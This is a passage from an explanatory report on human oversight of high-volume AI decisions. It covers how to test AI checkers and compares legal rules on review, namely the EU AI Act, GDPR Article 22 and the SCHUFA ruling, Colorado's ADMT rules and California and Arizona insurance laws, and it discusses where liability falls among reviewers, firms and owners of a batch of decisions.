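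Naito adds that when errors cause severe harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate. If a checker and its reviewers stop 90% of errors, but the organisation then automates ten times as many decisions, as many wrong decisions get through as before.

### What to know before relying on a checker

The most important measure of a checker is the share of the system's own errors that it catches. The checker's overall accuracy, or its success on another system's errors, can be misleading. This share is hard to measure because random checks find the system's errors so slowly.

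Planted errors are quicker to obtain, but they may be easier to spot than the mistakes that two models share, which neither would flag. The test should include real errors found through complaints, audits or later events. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted examples to measure how often models fail together. In the running example, 100 random cases would probably contain no errors, so someone would have to seek out known errors.

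False alarms are much easier to measure. When errors are rare, nearly every alert is false, so an organisation can estimate false alarms by running the checker on ordinary cases, without acting on the results, and counting the alerts. One hour would be enough to distinguish a checker that raises 104 alerts from one that raises 49.

The test cases also need to resemble the work the checker will do. *BenGER* (2026) tested AI judges on solutions to German legal problems. The AI's marks for whether a solution reached the right result had a correlation with people's marks of 0.76 when people had written the solutions, but 0.62 when AI had. A good record on human work may therefore overstate how well a checker will do on AI work. Similarly, the drop that Yang and colleagues found on private code suggests that a vendor's results on public data may overstate how well a checker will do on a company's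 private data.

An organisation should repeat the test whenever either model changes. Yang and colleagues found that a newer model could catch more bugs overall and still miss some that an older one had caught, with losses of up to 8.9%.

Finally, reviewers should sample the cases that the checker passes, because it raises no alert when it makes the same mistake as the system it checks. If the checker in the running example actually misses only one error in ten, the five reviewers would need almost 600 hours, doing nothing else, for a 95% chance of finding an error it missed. If it misses three of the five errors made each hour, they would need about 100 hours.

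## What does the law count as human oversight, and who answers for unreviewed decisions?

Even with good automated checkers, people don't examine most of a fast system's decisions. Whether an organisation may run such a system depends on what legally counts as human oversight. A law can require a person to review every case, require only that a person be able to intervene, or give people a right to a review after a decision harms them. In the running example, reviewing every case takes 500 people, but one person might be enough to watch the system and stop it.

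| Rule | Which cases must a person review? | Is review time a factor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None in general, but a person must be able to intervene | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Every match the user acts on, by two people | Not mentioned |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Certain fully automated decisions, if the person affected asks | Not mentioned |
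| Colorado's rules of November 2026 | Adverse decisions, if the person affected asks and review is commercially reasonable | Yes, as evidence that an earlier review was real |
| California and Arizona laws on health insurance | Every refusal on medical grounds | No minimum |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The main duty is in Article 14, which binds providers, the companies that develop the systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1). The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). Safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can build these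 in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

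Nothing on this list requires anyone to review each decision. In the running example, the power to override an output is of little use for the 4,950 cases an hour that nobody opens. Being aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

Article 14 doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. A regulator could decide that five people cannot "effectively" oversee 5,000 decisions an hour, but no regulator has had to interpret that word yet, because the duty is not in force.

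The fifth paragraph requires case-by-case review, but only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where two checks would be disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define "support", which could reasonably include enough time and colleagues, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

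Providers could close this gap by limiting reviewers' caseloads in the instructions that come with a system, which deployers must follow. If the instructions allowed each reviewer ten cases an hour, a deployer that assigned 1,000 would break the law. But a provider has little commercial reason to set a limit that makes its product more expensive to use.

Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for a period that suits its purpose and is at least six months. Six months would be too short in cancer screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Without the log, an auditor might not be able to tell what score the AI gave the scan.

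Critics have called these duties vague since the Act was a proposal. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft put little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, goes too far in objecting that nobody says who the overseer is, how to do the job or how to enforce the duty. Article 26 lists the qualifications an overseer needs, and authorities will be able to fine a deployer that ignores them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an organisation still can't work out from either article how many overseers it needs.

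### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so an organisation can't escape the category by having a person involved. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does a minor task, such as preparing a file. The draft also treats several linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so an organisation can't avoid the rules by splitting a decision into small steps.

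AI that reads mammograms will normally be high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. AI that judges whether people can repay a loan is also high-risk, as is AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance.

The draft excludes AI that handles health insurance claims, on the grounds that checking a claim against a policy is neither risk assessment nor pricing. If the final guidelines keep this exclusion, a European insurer could use a system like Cigna's PxDx to refuse claims and have no duty of oversight under Article 14. The exclusion fits the Act's wording better than its purpose, since a refused claim can hurt a patient more than a higher premium would.

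Trading, content moderation and ordinary software development are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also doesn't apply to systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like Maven.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays in technical standards and guidance were among the main reasons.

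Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14. If the bank retrains the model every few months, whether it stays exempt will depend on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

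The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products already covered by safety laws that give equal protection. That could include medical devices, so it is not yet certain how much of Article 14 will apply to mammography AI in 2028.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

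The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. They said that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They set no minimum review time, but 3.6 seconds is too short to consider all the data in a loan file.

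The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been denied a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

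Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to give the applicant a full explanation. SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 because it didn't decide on the loan, and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. The judgment therefore places a duty on the company that understands the score, even if someone at a bank signs the refusal.

The court did not define "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. That finding is weak evidence that bank staff reviewed carelessly, because careful staff would also follow a very accurate score in almost all cases. But an applicant needs an explanation either way, so the finding is a reasonable trigger for a remedy.

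### Colorado's rules on review time

Colorado has gone further than the EU in making review time a legal question. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Its duties apply only if an AI output "materially influences" the decision. The statute defines this as the output being "a non-de minimis factor", or more than a trivial one, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026).

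On 19 November 2026, the state's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, adopted rules that make it harder for a company to claim that its staff made a decision and the AI score hardly mattered. If an AI system ranks, scores or classifies a person or makes a recommendation about them, and the company looks at the result before or while it decides, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision (adopted text quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

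The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information. It can also show that this person had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager sees each candidate's AI score but also studies work samples and interviews everyone. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with a record of that work. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

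Businesses had asked for other tests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* proposed objective signs of meaningful human involvement, such as the authority to consider other factors and reject a recommendation. A doctor who signs refusals in batches might have that authority but not the time to use it. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemkaing* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, preferred the narrower test in California's general rules on automated decisions, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

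At an October hearing, some speakers wanted the test to depend on whether people actually relied on the AI, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Reliance is what matters, but outsiders can't observe it. A company can record what its staff read and how much time they had, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company.

A company that can't rebut the presumption has not broken the law, but it must tell people about the AI's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data and offer them a human review. In the running example, these steps would be far cheaper than hiring 500 reviewers to show that people made every decision independently. The rules will therefore probably lead to more notices and appeals at high volumes, not to full review.

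Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that when someone requests a review, the reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. Staney adds that AI may not assist the reviewer and that the company has 45 days to finish the review. A company could be short of reviewers for months before missing that deadline. If requests exceeded what its team could handle by a fifth, the wait would take more than seven months to reach 45 days.

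Companies have to offer these reviews only where it is commercially reasonable. That depends on factors including the possible harm, the cost and the availability of qualified staff, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company could therefore cite a shortage of reviewers as a reason not to offer a review. It would need specific evidence, but the exception weakens its incentive to hire more reviewers.

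The law also leaves out many of the organisations discussed here. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the law generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health insurers and most hospitals. The law also doesn't apply to state and local governments, so it wouldn't cover a system like MIDAS, which wrongly accused people in Michigan of benefit fraud.

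Colorado has not yet enforced the rules. Only the attorney general can do so, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Until there is an enforcement case, companies can only guess how many minutes are "reasonably necessary".

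### Health insurance in California and Arizona

California and Arizona require a person to examine every refusal of care on grounds of medical necessity. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. That person must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

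Limiting the duty to refusals makes it much easier to meet. If the system in the running example refused 6% of its cases, people would have to review 300 an hour. That would take 30 reviewers instead of 500, and they would see the decisions most likely to harm patients.

The insurer could also reduce the review load by paying more claims. If the law requires a proper review, paying for a cheap test, such as the nerve test Cigna considered adding to PxDx, may cost less than having a doctor examine the claim.

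But neither law sets a minimum review time. A doctor can't consider a patient's history without opening the file, so California's rule should prevent decisions based on billing codes alone. The doctor could still open the file, glance at it for ten seconds and sign. To detect this, a regulator would need the insurer's records of which files its doctors opened and for how long.

The patients' case against Cigna began before either of these laws existed and concerns what the patients' insurance plans promised, so it doesn't test the laws. Still, the judge's view that a doctor can't satisfy such a promise by pushing a button suggests how a court might interpret a duty of individual review.

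### Do oversight laws legitimise unsafe systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that many of these laws do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then make a flawed system look safe. An agency can adopt it on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and can blame that person when errors get through.

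Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and submit both to public review before using it. An agency using the system in the running example would have to measure how many errors its five reviewers catch at the planned workload, and would learn before launch that they would never see 99% of the cases.

People can oversee algorithms effectively in some settings. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Green's argument is strongest where reviewers have too much work to review cases properly and an agency cites them as its main safeguard. It is also hard to prove that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems, because governments might have bought the same systems without the rules.

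In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a reviewer can end up taking the blame for an automated system's failure. Elish compares the person nearest to the system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that this person protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts emphasised the operators' errors although their instruments had misled them.

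In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had not adequately guarded against driver complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some blame was fair because Vasquez had a real chance to watch the road, but a reviewer with 3.6 seconds per case has no real chance to check each decision.

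Defenders of oversight laws can reply that firms would not pay for review without a legal duty. Such duties have had mixed results. Germany requires two radiologists to read every screening mammogram, and its programme pays for both. Many American states required a company doctor to review medical refusals, yet internal documents suggest that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each. One likely reason is that screening programmes count missed cancers, which eventually reveals poor reading. An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, and outsiders rarely learn how often its doctors disagree with the software.

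Another reply is that lawmakers should define the duty better instead of abandoning it. Crootof and colleagues want them to decide what the person is there to do and provide the conditions for doing it. If the person is there to catch errors, those conditions could include a maximum caseload, as the EU's data protection supervisor recommends. A reviewer can get around a minimum review time by leaving a file open, so testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would give better evidence that the review works. Better drafting would answer much of Green's criticism, provided that no system goes into use until its reviewers have passed such a test.

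### Reviewer, firm or owner of a batch

Making individual reviewers liable is fair only if they can control how well they review. In the running example, a reviewer who examines ten cases an hour and catches 70% of the errors approves a wrong decision about once every 333 hours, while one who signs 1,000 an hour without reading them approves a wrong decision every hour. The employer chose the workload, so the reviewer's care explains little of that difference. A reviewer who risked punishment for each error might refuse the job or reject sound decisions to be safe.

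A firm can hire reviewers, slow the system down or replace it, so holding the firm liable is more likely to change how it works. Recent laws mostly place liability on firms. The AI Act's fines apply to providers and deployers. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules make manufacturers liable for defective software that injures people, even if nobody was negligent. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

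Liability gives a firm a financial reason to review decisions only if the errors prevented would have cost it more than the review does. Suppose each review costs $6, 0.1% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. Random review then costs about $8,600 per error prevented. If only one victim in ten claims compensation, each successful claim would have to cost the firm more than $86,000 for reviewing every decision to save it money. Reviewing only the system's 50 most uncertain cases, three of which are wrong, costs about $140 per error prevented.

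A liable firm will therefore tend to send uncertain cases to people and accept the errors the system makes with high confidence. This is a reasonable use of money if victims notice those errors and the firm compensates them. It works badly for a missed cancer, because the patient may never learn that it was visible on the scan. Regulators would have to require audits of such decisions, since compensation claims would reveal too few errors.

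A firm could also make one person responsible for a whole batch of decisions, one of the options Romanchuk and Bondar propose for filling the responsibility vacuum. That person would answer for the system's error rate instead of claiming to have understood each case. They could do this without reviewing every decision, because a large enough random audit can show whether the error rate is below a stated limit. They would need the power to stop the system and the budget to have enough cases checked.

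American trading rules already require a similar statement from a broker's chief executive, who must certify the firm's controls every year. But before its software failed, Knight Capital had concluded that it complied with those rules. An owner's statement should therefore be based on measured errors rather than a list of controls.

The firm should remain liable as well. Otherwise it could just blame a more senior employee, and few employees could afford to compensate thousands of people. An owner's assurance about the whole batch also doesn't help someone whose claim the system wrongly refused. That person needs someone with the authority to reopen the case and reverse the decision.
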